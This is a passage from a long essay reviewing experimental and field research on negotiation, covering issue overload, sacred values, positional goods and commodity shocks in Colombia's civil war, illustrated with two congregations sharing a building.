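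Students who negotiated three issues averaged 789 points, and those who negotiated seven averaged 737. The three-issue group found about 40 per cent of the extra value available from trading, compared with 25 per cent for the seven-issue group. Time pressure probably did not cause the gap, because the seven-issue pairs used an average of 19 of their 30 minutes. Students with seven issues set lower goals before negotiating, and afterwards they were worse at guessing how many points each outcome was worth to the other person. Either difference could statistically account for the gap in points, but Arnold and O'Connor did not vary goals or accuracy directly, so this is weaker evidence about causes.

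Because the total value was fixed, this experiment measures the harm from complexity without any benefit from added value. Warsitzka's dissertation describes experiments that tested both effects. When nine issues had the same total value as five, pairs with nine earned less. When the nine issues were worth twice as much, pairs with nine earned more in total but missed a larger share of the possible gains.

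People may also be less happy with a better deal. Charles Naquin found that people who negotiated over eight issues earned more together than people who negotiated over four, but were less satisfied. Their lower satisfaction matters if they have to live with the agreement afterwards.

### How people miss the trades

People seem to cope with a long agenda by sorting it into smaller groups of issues, which is called *issue bracketing*. This makes each group easier to think about, but it can separate issues that the parties should trade against each other.

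Suppose the congregations now have four issues. Elm Street cares more about the starting time and the length of the service, and Mill Road cares more about the kitchen and the dining tables. Each issue is worth 8 to the congregation that cares more about it and 2 to the other. If they discuss the service first and lunch second, as seems natural, neither discussion contains a good trade, because the same congregation cares more about both issues. If they meet halfway on everything, each gets 10. If they instead discuss the starting time together with the kitchen, and the length of the service together with the tables, they can make a trade in each discussion and get 16 each.

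*How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) reports four experiments on this habit with 815 participants. People who faced more issues made more groups with few issues in each, rather than larger groups. This separated issues that could have been traded against each other and led to worse agreements.

The dissertation describes an experiment that tested this explanation directly by controlling whether the tradeable issues were in the same group or in different ones. With this controlled, having more issues no longer made agreements worse, which is better evidence than a correlation between grouping and results. But bracketing may not be the whole explanation, because Warsitzka found that people already group issues when they have only five, and in his earlier analysis agreements got worse only beyond five.

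### Packages that stay open

A better agenda might improve joint outcomes when talks cover many issues. *Structuring success* (2026) compares a simultaneous agenda, in which the parties discuss all the issues together, with an *issue-packaging agenda*, in which they discuss the issues in smaller sets. In the first of two experiments, packaging led to better joint outcomes, particularly when the parties kept to it throughout the talks.

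The second experiment suggests why packaging can help even though sorting issues into groups also makes people miss trades. Packaging helped only if the parties left every package open until they reached a final agreement. They could then concentrate on a few issues at a time and still exchange a concession in one package for one in another. The parties who benefited from packaging also understood each other's priorities better and made more trades.

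For Elm Street and Mill Road, this is in tension with the case for a binding lease, which protects what each has already won. Settling the starting time for good before they discuss the kitchen would prevent the best trade. They could keep the old lease as a fallback and treat every new concession as provisional. Even then, a good agenda only helps people see a trade, and they may still refuse it if it offends their values.

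### Bargaining with an AI landlord

In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether people have the same trouble when they bargain with an AI system. The 32 participants played tenants, and the landlord was played by OpenAI's GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's best models. Each participant negotiated over one, three, five and seven issues, such as rent, pets and the length of the lease. They did this first without help and then with a display of likely agreements.

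Each issue had seven options. For utility bills, the landlord's favourite option gave the landlord 95 points and the tenant 5, while the tenant's favourite gave the tenant 110 and the landlord 20. The middle option totalled 120 points. The option next to the tenant's favourite had the highest total, 135, but neither side could know this from its own payoffs.

The display coloured an option green if it was good for the tenant and the landlord seemed likely to accept it. Software estimated this likelihood from the landlord's offers. Suppose all seven options start out equally likely and the landlord proposes the fourth. The software gives that option a weight of 0.8, its two neighbours 0.4 each and the other four 0.1 each. The weights add up to 2, so the fourth option gets a probability of 40 per cent, its neighbours 20 per cent each and the rest 5 per cent each. The software repeats this after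 every offer, adjusting for how consistent the landlord has been and which options the landlord seems to have ruled out. A second part of the display showed how close the two sides were to an overall deal.

The table shows how the tenants' payoffs, as a percentage of the most they could have earned, changed as the number of issues rose. Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, and a change of 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large.

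| Number of issues | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | +0.67 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| From 3 to 5 | −1.12 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| From 5 to 7 | −0.97 | −0.23 (not significant) |

Without the display, tenants did about as well with three issues as with one, but much worse with five and worse again with seven. With it, their results did not decline significantly. The display also brought agreements closer to the Pareto frontier, by 5.5 points with three issues, 8.9 with five and 12.4 with seven, but made almost no difference with one issue.

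The tenants' payoff fell as the number of issues rose, but the joint payoff of tenant and landlord did not change significantly. The landlord may have gained some of what the tenants lost, in which case the extra issues mainly favoured the side that could keep track of them. But the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate fall in the joint payoff.

The tenants may also have improved partly through practice, because everyone used the display second. The study didn't test negotiations with four issues, so the point where performance starts to fall is uncertain. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai contradict themselves about whether the display made the conversations shorter or longer.

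Parmar and Silpasuwanchai gave all the issues equal weight, which is the study's most important limit for the question of joint gains. Equal weights help isolate the effect of the number of issues, but they remove much of the reason for logrolling. If the two sides choose the middle option for both rent and the length of the lease, they get 235 points between them. If the landlord gets its favourite rent and the tenant gets the shortest lease, they get 240, and the tenant is 5 points worse off than with the middle options. Elm Street and Mill Road raised their joint gains by 60 per cent with a similar swap, because each cared much more about one issue than the other. The study is therefore better evidence that people lose track of a long agenda than that they miss valuable trades between issues.

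## Negotiation experiments: are values harder to trade than resources?

People who negotiate over rent and utility bills may overlook a good trade, but few would think it wrong to make one. A congregation may think it wrong to bargain over its hour of worship. To find out how much this difference in attitude matters, psychologists keep the possible deals the same and change only the negotiators' reasons for wanting them.

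### The same deals for different reasons

Elm Street and Mill Road each raised their payoff from 5 to 8 by trading the starting time for the kitchen. Suppose volunteers are randomly split into two groups to act out this negotiation. One group reads that Elm Street wants an early start because many members work on Sunday afternoons, and the other reads that it wants one because scripture commands prayer at dawn. Every agreement is worth the same points in both groups, so if the scripture group earns less, the stated reason is the likely cause.

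Schuster and colleagues used this design in a study where 253 people each played the manager of a travel company. The manager and another company had to choose four of twelve sites for new hotels. Some participants read a company code that endorsed sustainable travel, and others read market research on their customers' taste for nightlife. Both documents gave participants a reason to prefer central sites. The other company wanted remote sites, either to protect local traditions or because its customers liked seclusion. Four sites suited the participant, four suited the other company, and four were compromises that neither preferred. The best joint deal gave each company some of its favourites and left out the compromises.

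This design isolates the effect of the reason, but it probably understates the difficulty of real value conflicts, because participants acted on a code of values they had read a few minutes earlier. Also, neither company condemned what the other wanted, the way Prude condemns Lewd's reading in Sen's paradox.

### Lower joint gains

In Harinck and Druckman's experiment, pairs in a value conflict generally reached lower joint outcomes than pairs in a resource conflict. *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two experiments, with 176 and 310 participants, in which the sides' values differed but were not opposed. In both, people who negotiated for the sake of values were more averse to trade-offs and offered more compromises. According to the description of the published data, only the larger experiment measured joint outcomes, and these people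 achieved lower ones.

*The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen, 2000) found that people negotiating over interests were more inclined than people negotiating over values to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. Those negotiating over interests were also less motivated to cooperate, although Schuster and colleagues cite the paper as finding the opposite. But in a second study, people negotiating over interests made more trade-offs and reached higher joint outcomes, and a field study produced the same result. People in a value conflict may therefore start out more willing to cooperate but still make fewer trade-offs.

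The hotel experiment gave a weaker result. Participants proposed eight sites over two rounds, and those with a code of values chose an average of 2.7 compromise sites, compared with 1.7 for those who followed customer demand. But the groups did not differ significantly on a finer measure, how much the other company gained for each point the participant gave up. Schuster and colleagues suggest that this measure depends on participants studying the scores closely, which people in online studies may not do.

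People in a value conflict might fail to notice a good trade, notice it and refuse, or be insulted by the offer. An added option that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

### Trades that people overlook

If Elm Street has not realised how much Mill Road cares about the kitchen, information should solve the problem. Some evidence suggests that values make good deals harder to see. In the hotel experiment, participants rated, on a seven-point scale, the chance of finding a solution that would satisfy both sides. Among those given no advice on how to negotiate, people who followed customer demand averaged 6.1 and people with a code of values averaged 5.1. Among those given advice, the averages were 5.8 and 5.4. In the 2020 experiments, people perceived a clash of values even though the values were compatible.

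Yet information does not seem to be enough. Schuster, Majer and Trötschel told some negotiators what the other side wanted and why. They expected this to help less in a value conflict, but the results were inconclusive. In a later paper, Schuster and colleagues interpret the same experiments as evidence that value-driven negotiators pass up trades even when they know enough to find them.

Extra time has a similar limitation. *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (Harinck and De Dreu, 2004) compared negotiations under high and low time pressure. With less pressure, people got stuck early more often. Those negotiating over interests then changed their approach and looked for deals that suited both sides, but those negotiating over values did not. A longer meeting may help two congregations that both need the kitchen, but if they disagree about doctrine, they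 may spend the extra time repeating the same arguments.

### Trades that people notice and refuse

A trade usually means winning on one issue and losing on another. Suppose Elm Street believes it has religious duties to start early and to sing a particular hymn. Giving up the hymn to secure the early start would abandon one duty altogether, while starting slightly later and singing the hymn every other week would honour both in part. Schuster and colleagues suggest that value-driven negotiators try to limit the harm on each issue instead of seeking the best overall result. This would explain why the negotiators proposed so many hotel sites that neither company wanted.

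People may resist compromise when their own convictions are at stake. Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* describes research by the political scientist Timothy Ryan on citizens who connect a political issue with fundamental principles of right and wrong. These citizens tend to oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them, and forgo material gains. Ryan found the same pattern on economic issues, so people can resist compromise in disputes over money too.

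One response is to change how negotiators approach the talks. In the hotel experiment, half the participants read advice to be collaborative, curious and creative. The table shows average results with and without this advice. The satisfaction figures cover only the 191 people who reached the best joint deal, so they compare satisfaction with equally good deals.

| Measure | Values, no advice | Values, advice | Customer demand, no advice | Customer demand, advice |
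|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 5.22 | 5.47 | 5.32 |
| Respect for the other negotiator (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 5.66 |
| Other side's gain per point given up | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The advice made value-driven negotiators more satisfied and more respectful, but they did not trade more. Schuster and colleagues say the advice increased trading among those who followed customer demand, but the rise from 0.67 to 0.81 was not statistically significant. All four groups averaged less than 1, which means that, on average, negotiators gave up more than the other side gained.

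The satisfaction result may still matter, because people who feel better about a deal are more willing to negotiate again. But the simulated opponent accepted only the best joint deal and eventually proposed it if the participant hadn't. Satisfaction might not improve in the same way with an opponent trying to take as much as possible.

Harinck and Druckman had more success at improving the deals themselves. Before the talks, they asked some negotiators to think positively about the other person, an exercise called *other-affirmation*. After this exercise, pairs in a value conflict reached better deals than pairs in a resource conflict, the reverse of the usual pattern. Stressing the parties' shared identity did not have this benefit. Differences in logrolling and in *forcing*, or pressing one's own position, partly explained the gap between the two kinds of conflict.

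The experiment divided 127 pairs among eight conditions, about 16 in each, so the reversal needs further testing. *Values and interests* (Harinck and Druckman, 2019) compared explicit and implicit affirmation of the other side under different styles of mediation. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator produced the best joint outcomes. But this experiment compared only ways of affirming the other side, so it does not show how much better they are than no affirmation.

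It is also unclear why affirmation works. Illes cites an earlier experiment in which affirmation led people to see the other party as part of their own identity. If that were the whole explanation, the appeal to shared identity should have helped too. Harinck and Druckman suggest instead that affirmation makes people less defensive about their opinions and more concerned with their own interests, which may leave them freer to bargain for what they want on other issues.

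Negotiators can also change the agenda. Illes describes studies in which the parties discussed their conflicting values in a workshop before bargaining. This separated the question of who was right from that of who would get what, and made the bargaining easier.

The most useful new options are probably those that serve both values on the same issue. In the hotel experiment, participants could only choose sites from a list. They did not have the option of building anywhere as long as the hotel met high environmental standards and promoted local culture, although some proposed similar ideas in their closing messages. Adding a thirteenth site would only have given them something else to trade. An agreement on standards would have been like a small version of Forethought's hybrid goods, and might have removed the need to trade one value for another.

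### Offers that insult

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied cases in which people object to being offered a trade as well as to the trade itself. He defined a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as so important that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them (quoted in Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009, *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*). A proposal to make such an exchange is a *taboo trade-off*.

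In a study published in 2000, Tetlock's team asked some people to consider paying someone to clean their house and others to consider a market in human body parts. Those who considered the market were angrier, thought worse of anyone who would permit it, and were more willing to cut off contact with such a person. Sacred values need not be religious. According to Scientific American, some people would not support a rival of their home team for any amount of money.

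In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people in a real conflict respond to such offers. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza, all of whom opposed compromise on the issues in question. They classed participants as *moral absolutists* if they rejected a compromise no matter how much it would benefit their own people. This group included 46 per cent of the settlers (on land), 54 per cent of the students, and about four fifths of the refugees (on the right to return to their former homes).

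Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, assigned at random. One contained only the basic deal, one added a benefit, and one added a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives an example for each group. Every deal would have created two states.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to their sacred right of return |
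| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

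The added benefits reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. A benefit other than money had a similar effect on absolutist settlers, who reacted more angrily to a deal that promised peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism than to the basic deal.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists in all three groups less angry. Among settlers, they reduced the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. Among refugees, they roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack. These concessions added nothing material. The settlers' basic deal already ruled out taking in refugees, for example, and the Palestinians' deals already gave them a state in the West Bank. The concessions also did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

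In interviews in 2006, leaders on both sides also gave great weight to words. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, wanted Israel to apologise for the events of 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once Israel felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

The results have limits. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers used one-tailed statistical tests, which make it easier to confirm a predicted effect. They measured anger and support for violence, but someone who is less angry about a deal may still reject it. They also compared a benefit with no benefit, so they did not show that a larger payment causes more anger than a smaller one.

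Later studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) found that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred and disapproved more of deals to end it when the deals included money. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) lists several other studies in which incentives backfired. But each of these studies shares at least one author with the original experiments, and a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

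A richer donor doesn't help when the offer is an insult. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007), in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, argue that a settlement may require concessions that acknowledge the other side's core concerns. Mill Road might refuse any sum of money to drop its objection to the hymn, but soften if Elm Street apologised for calling its members heretics. How people make an offer may matter too. According to *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, showing sadness invites exploitation in ordinary bargaining but has the opposite effect when the issue is sacred.

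Material benefits may still have a place in such a settlement. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports a survey of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. These combine practical benefits with recognition, whereas Ginges and colleagues tested benefits and symbolic concessions separately. But a deal that appeals to a population overall may still enrage its absolutists.

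### How firm is a sacred value?

People may call a value sacred more readily than they would act on it. Sheikh and colleagues gave 334 Americans 31 pairs of opposing statements, on subjects ranging from belief in God to Macs and PCs, and asked whether any amount of money would persuade them to switch sides. On average, participants said no amount would persuade them on 22 of the 31. Some would surely switch if offered real money, but in an earlier study, such answers strongly predicted whether people would sell their position for real money.

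Tenbrunsel and colleagues call an issue *pseudo-sacred* if people refuse to trade it only when they can bear the consequences of refusing. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs, with one playing a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that considered the forest sacred. The two sides had to agree on how many of four groves to cut, how to cut them, and how many educational facilities the company would sponsor. Before the talks, some students wrote passionately about the principles at stake, while others wrote about their general approach.

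If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. When both sides thought they had a 75 per cent chance of winning there, 21 per cent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent of the others. When both thought they had only a 25 per cent chance, none of the pairs who had written about principles failed, compared with 8 per cent of the others, but this difference was not significant. So a focus on principle made agreement less likely only when both sides thought they had a good chance in court.

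Those failures were wasteful. With good prospects in court, the company could expect to make $1 million and the tribe to lose 1,000 points. If the company had cut all four groves by the gentler method and sponsored four educational facilities, it would have made $2.2 million and the tribe would have lost only 320 points.

The evidence is thin, because the difference between 21 and 4 per cent is about five pairs against one. The scoring also treated the forest as less than sacred from the start. The tribe lost 800 points for each grove cleared and gained 400 for each educational facility, so two facilities exactly made up for one grove. Students who accepted these scores had already accepted that sacred land could be traded, whereas the settlers and refugees whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed were given no such scores.

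Even so, the experiment suggests a drawback of wealth that Drexler's argument leaves out. If growth improves what each side has without an agreement, both can more easily refuse to compromise on their values. Elm Street might drop its demand for the hymn if it would otherwise have nowhere to meet, but insist on it once it owns a second hall.

New options may also create sacred values. Iran's nuclear programme was fairly recent, yet some Iranians already refused to put a price on it. Sheikh and colleagues followed 600 young Palestinians over several years and found that those who took part in more religious ritual were more likely to hold disputed issues sacred, especially if they felt their people were under threat. Other differences between the young people may explain this correlation. If threats do have this effect, Elm Street could weaken its own position by buying loudspeakers to bargain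 for more rent, because Mill Road might come to regard a quiet service as sacred and refuse to trade it.

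## Surveys on relative standing: goods that growth cannot multiply

Wealth may also fail to settle a dispute when nothing sacred is at stake. Some goods have a price, but nobody can make more of them, so they stay scarce however rich people become.

### One plot by the sea

Suppose Elm Street and Mill Road both want the last plot on the seafront for a summer camp. Elm Street has an income of £200,000 a year and Mill Road has £160,000, and each will spend up to half its income on the plot. At an auction, Mill Road drops out at £80,000 and Elm Street gets the plot for just over that. If both incomes doubled, Mill Road would drop out at £160,000 and Elm Street would still get the plot, but it would pay twice as much and the gain would go to the seller.

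Both congregations can buy twice as much of everything else, but growth has not helped settle their dispute over the plot. Mill Road would have won the plot if its income alone had doubled.

The economist Fred Hirsch built a theory on this in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted goods that better technology can keep multiplying with goods whose supply cannot grow much without spoiling them, as Tyssedal (2025) explains in *What is a positional good*. The goods with limited supply include leisure land, old master paintings and leadership jobs. When too many people want such a good, the richest may outbid the rest, as with seafront land. If access is open, the good gets crowded, as when each new suburb cuts the previous one off from the countryside. Employers filling a few top jobs may ask for more qualifications, so candidates study longer to compete for the same number of posts.

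Hirsch expected growth to revive conflict over distribution because, once most people have enough food and clothing, they turn to goods that growth cannot supply, and one person's gain is again largely another's loss. *Standing on each other's shoulders* (Gershuny, 1978) objects that growth consists of much more than rising prices for scarce goods. The blog post *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) accepts that some goods are inherently limited but finds his conclusion needlessly gloomy. The seafront example supports these critics about living standards, but it supports Hirsch about the dispute itself.

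Supply is also rarely completely fixed. Tyssedal notes that a new road can relieve congestion and rewilding can create more nature, so these contests are only roughly zero-sum.

### When rank is the point

The sea view would be pleasant even if nobody else wanted it. A tower built to outdo the neighbours is a positional good in the sense used so far, which is close to the economist Robert Frank's. Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's category "fixed supply goods" to avoid confusion. The two categories overlap at the top of any ranking, since only one tower can be the tallest.

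A *positional externality* is the harm that one person's spending on rank does to everyone else's standing. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares the result to an arms race. He says most people would accept a smaller house if it were larger than other people's, but would choose a longer holiday even if others had longer ones still. People therefore work more to pay for a larger house. When everyone does this, nobody moves up the ranking, and everyone has less time off. If people cared about rank equally for houses and holidays, the two incentives would cancel out and there would be no race.

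Frank's evidence includes the size of new American houses. Their median size grew by more than 30 per cent, from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner's income grew by only about 15 per cent. He thinks the rich built bigger houses, which raised the standard for people just below them, and so on down the income scale. Cheaper borrowing could also explain some of the growth.

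Frank favours taxes that discourage such spending. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on his work, accepts that the scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that he overstates the case for government action. Restraint may not benefit everyone. In the *Cardinal Sins* model, the spending pattern that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than an unrestrained contest would. Both congregations gained by leaving their towers unbuilt because they were evenly matched, but a family that expected to own the tallest tower in San Gimignano had less reason to welcome a cap.

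### Choosing between two worlds

To measure the desire for rank, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard to choose between a lower income that was more than others earned and a higher income that was less than others earned, with prices the same in both cases (*Is More Always Better?*, 1998). About half chose the lower income with the higher rank, though this halved their purchasing power. People cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence, and least in holidays. In a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway, quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa*, rank mattered least for goods that included health and safety. People were also more likely to choose rank for public goods than for private ones.

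Surveys in other countries have found a broadly similar order. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others*, surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that rank mattered a great deal for income and cars, but not for leisure or car safety. But *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* reports that people cared about rank even in holidays and insurance, and about absolute amounts even in cars and housing.

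*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) surveyed 1,552 people in Germany and let them state no preference. For income, 32.8 per cent chose rank, compared with 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than the larger absolute amount. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank for everything except debt, which suggests that the question measures what it is meant to.

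| Choice | Higher rank | More in absolute terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House size (Frank) | 3,000 sq ft; others 2,000 | 4,000 sq ft; others 6,000 | Most choose rank |
| Holidays (Frank) | 2 weeks; others 1 | 4 weeks; others 6 | Most choose the longer holiday |
| Yearly income (Solnick and Hemenway) | $50,000; others $25,000 | $100,000; others $200,000 | About half chose rank |
| Monthly income (Behringer and colleagues) | €3,000; others €2,000 | €4,000; others €6,000 | 32.8% chose rank |

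The Germans had to give up only a quarter of the larger income, yet fewer of them chose rank. The option to have no preference and the different samples may each account for some of the difference.

### Rank or equality?

A more serious flaw in the two-world question is that it offers no world where all are equal, so someone who merely dislikes being far below other people has to choose the world where they are above everyone else. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact*, repeated the survey with an equal world added, and most people's choices now reflected a wish for equality rather than rank. Macko (2025) used a similar design in *Greed and Social Preferences*. The equal world gave participants the same amount as the world where they outranked others, so they gave up nothing more by choosing it. Among the 137 participants, less greedy people were more likely to choose equality.

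This matters for conflict because everyone can be equal at once. If Elm Street builds only to avoid being overshadowed, a tie like the one in Beirut satisfies both sides.

### How much would people pay?

*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, reports five experiments with 4,934 Americans, about a thousand in each. Participants chose between societies that differed in the participant's own income, the average income, and what others believed the participant earned. To discourage self-flattering answers, the main version asked people to predict what most participants would choose and paid them extra if they were right.

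Respondents' choices implied that, on average, they would give up 0.164 per cent of their own income to lower average income by 1 per cent. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $82. If people cared only about how their income compared with the average, the figure would be 1 per cent. By this estimate, a rise in income for everybody is worth about five sixths as much to each person as the same rise for that person alone.

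People also differ in ways the average does not show. Bottan and colleagues estimate that 58.6 per cent of people prefer poorer peers and 41.4 per cent prefer richer ones, perhaps because rich neighbours pay for better public services. In a separate experiment on school grades, people on average wanted their peers to do better.

People would give up 0.259 per cent of their income to have others believe they earned 1 per cent more. Bottan and colleagues calculate that being richer than others matters at most 19.3 per cent as much as looking richer. If so, visible wealth, such as a bell tower, should provoke much more rivalry than a large bank balance.

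However, when Bottan and colleagues asked people what they would choose for themselves, people on average preferred to look poorer. The researchers think they were embarrassed to admit their real preference. But people also tend to believe that others care more about status than they do themselves, so predictions about the majority may exaggerate the desire for it. People's real preference could lie anywhere between their own stated choices and their predictions about the majority.

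Hypothetical choices are better at showing which goods people compete over than how much they would sacrifice for rank. Choosing whether to work longer for rank is closer to a decision people actually face. In *Keeping Up by Working More*, Obst (2025) had university students choose repeatedly between higher income and shorter hours. The share choosing income rose from 36 to 47 per cent when the choice affected their standing. This was also a survey, but there is some evidence from behaviour. Frank cites research which found that a woman was 16 to 25 per cent more likely to seek paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband did.

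### Does growth make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people tend to be happier than their poorer compatriots, but that a country's average happiness does not seem to rise as it grows richer over the decades. Concern for rank would explain this *Easterlin paradox*, because a pay rise moves one person up the ranking, whereas general growth leaves everyone's rank unchanged. Frank relies on this argument and on Erzo Luttmer's finding that people are less happy when their neighbours earn more.

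Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers made the best-known case against the Easterlin paradox in 2008. They found that people in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, and that satisfaction rises with income about as much between countries as within them. If only rank among compatriots mattered, average satisfaction should be about the same in every country. They also argued that satisfaction in Japan appeared flat over time partly because the survey questions had changed.

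Easterlin's best reply is that comparing countries at one moment does not show what happens to a country as it grows. Happiness rises in booms and falls in recessions, so growth can look beneficial over a few years, but he and his colleagues found no clear link between growth and happiness over ten years or more. The United States is a strong example, because incomes there have grown greatly since the early 1970s and average happiness has not.

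Such trends are hard to interpret, because people who expect more from life may mean something different by "very happy". *Assume the Positional* accordingly treats the usefulness of comparing happiness over time as one of the assumptions Frank needs. Even if happiness has stayed flat, the reason may be that people get used to wealth rather than that they care about rank. Growth would then disappoint them without putting them in conflict. Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) note in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How* that causal evidence on the effects of income comparisons is limited.

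Stevenson and Wolfers's comparison is a serious problem for the view that only rank matters, but much less of one for the view that rank matters somewhat. The survey by Bottan and colleagues supports only the weaker view.

### Losing in comfort

Drexler replies that vast wealth softens worries about rank "to some degree", since everyone can live well even if some have far more. This is plausible for the seafront plot, because a congregation that loses it can build an excellent camp inland.

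It is less plausible where rank determines access to something else. *Priority and position* (Freiman 2013) gives the examples of job opportunities, self-respect and social inclusion, all of which may depend on how one's education or wealth compares with other people's. Frank points out that a family that spends less than its neighbours on housing may have to send its children to a below-average school, even if nobody in the family is envious. If both sides in a lawsuit become ten times richer, both can hire better lawyers, but one will still lose.

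New technology can supply part of such a good and leave the rest scarce. Hirsch's son Donald, in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put its course materials online for free, the university stressed that they were not an MIT education. Anyone could now use the lectures, but places there remained scarce. He adds that education is not purely a contest, because a better-educated workforce can make everyone more prosperous.

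### More contests to win

Another reply is that a richer society has more kinds of contest, so more people can excel at something. Elm Street could have the tallest tower and Mill Road the best choir. If a hundred people enter a single contest, one comes first. If they enter a hundred unrelated contests, and each person is equally likely to win any of them, about 63 will come first at least once.

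Frank's claim that people care mainly about local rank supports this idea. He argues that employees who value rank most in effect pay their colleagues to rank below them. They take jobs where they stand near the top and accept less pay than their output would justify, while colleagues lower down earn more than theirs would.

This works only if some people mind ranking low less than others do. The contests must also be separate, but money helps people win many of them. And if status depends mostly on what others think, a singing prize does little for the winner's status in a town where people admire only towers.

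### Recognition and dominance

Solnick, Hemenway and their successors asked about incomes, houses and grades rather than flags or state churches, so applying their results to value conflicts takes some guesswork. A useful test is how one side would react if the other received exactly the same thing. For example, if Elm Street wants its founding day to be a public holiday, the test is how it would react if the town, which can now afford a second holiday, gave Mill Road one too.

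| Why Elm Street wants the holiday | Its reaction to a holiday for Mill Road |
|---|---|
| It needs a free day for its festival | Indifferent |
| It wants to be Mill Road's equal | Content |
| It wants to be the town's leading church | Opposed, because the honour is no longer exclusive |
| It wants the town to reject false doctrine | Opposed, even if Elm Street gets three holidays |

The holiday is a positional good only for people who want to rank above others. People who object to it because they consider its doctrine false resemble Prude, who objects to Lewd's reading, and they would still object if they won a higher rank. If Celse's result carries over to recognition, many people who seem to want supremacy may really want equality, which a town can grant. In the survey by Ginges and colleagues, absolutists grew less angry when the other side gave up a sacred claim. Recognition can also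 be mutual, because each side can make such a gesture to the other.

Cultural dominance is harder to share. A town can print its street signs in two languages, but one has to come first. Two faiths cannot both have a majority of the population. The finding that people care more about rank in public goods than in private ones suggests that contests over cultural dominance could be especially fierce.

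People may also see competition where there is none. In *Zero-Sum Views Reduce Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, a study of 2,116 British adults, Balietti and Marino-Fages (2025) encouraged some participants to see social and economic life as zero-sum. Those participants then gave less to international anti-poverty organisations and were slightly less favourable to migration and trade. A congregation with a zero-sum outlook might likewise oppose a neighbouring congregation's holiday even though its own holiday was never at risk.

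## Field evidence: new wealth, new technology and real disputes

Changes in world prices let researchers study how people respond to real gains in wealth, rather than how they say in surveys that they would feel about a neighbour's good fortune. When the price of coffee or oil jumps, some regions grow richer for reasons unrelated to their local feuds, and researchers can measure whether people there fight more or less.

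### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war began in the 1960s with a communist insurgency. By the 1990s it involved left-wing guerrillas, the government, and right-wing paramilitary groups, many of them private armies that landowners and drug barons had formed to fight the guerrillas. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied how the prices of two major exports affected the war. Higher coffee prices reduced violence in places that grew coffee, while higher oil prices increased it in places that produced oil.

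In a 2009 draft, Dube and Vargas used a record of more than 21,000 war-related events between 1988 and 2005, compiled from newspapers and reports from priests in remote areas. They compared changes in violence in municipalities that produced a lot of a commodity with changes in those that produced little or none. Suppose the coffee price falls, and attacks rise from 10 to 15 in a coffee town and from 10 to 12 in a town that grows no coffee. They would attribute only three of the coffee town's five extra attacks to the price, on the assumption that attacks there would otherwise have risen by two, as in the other town.

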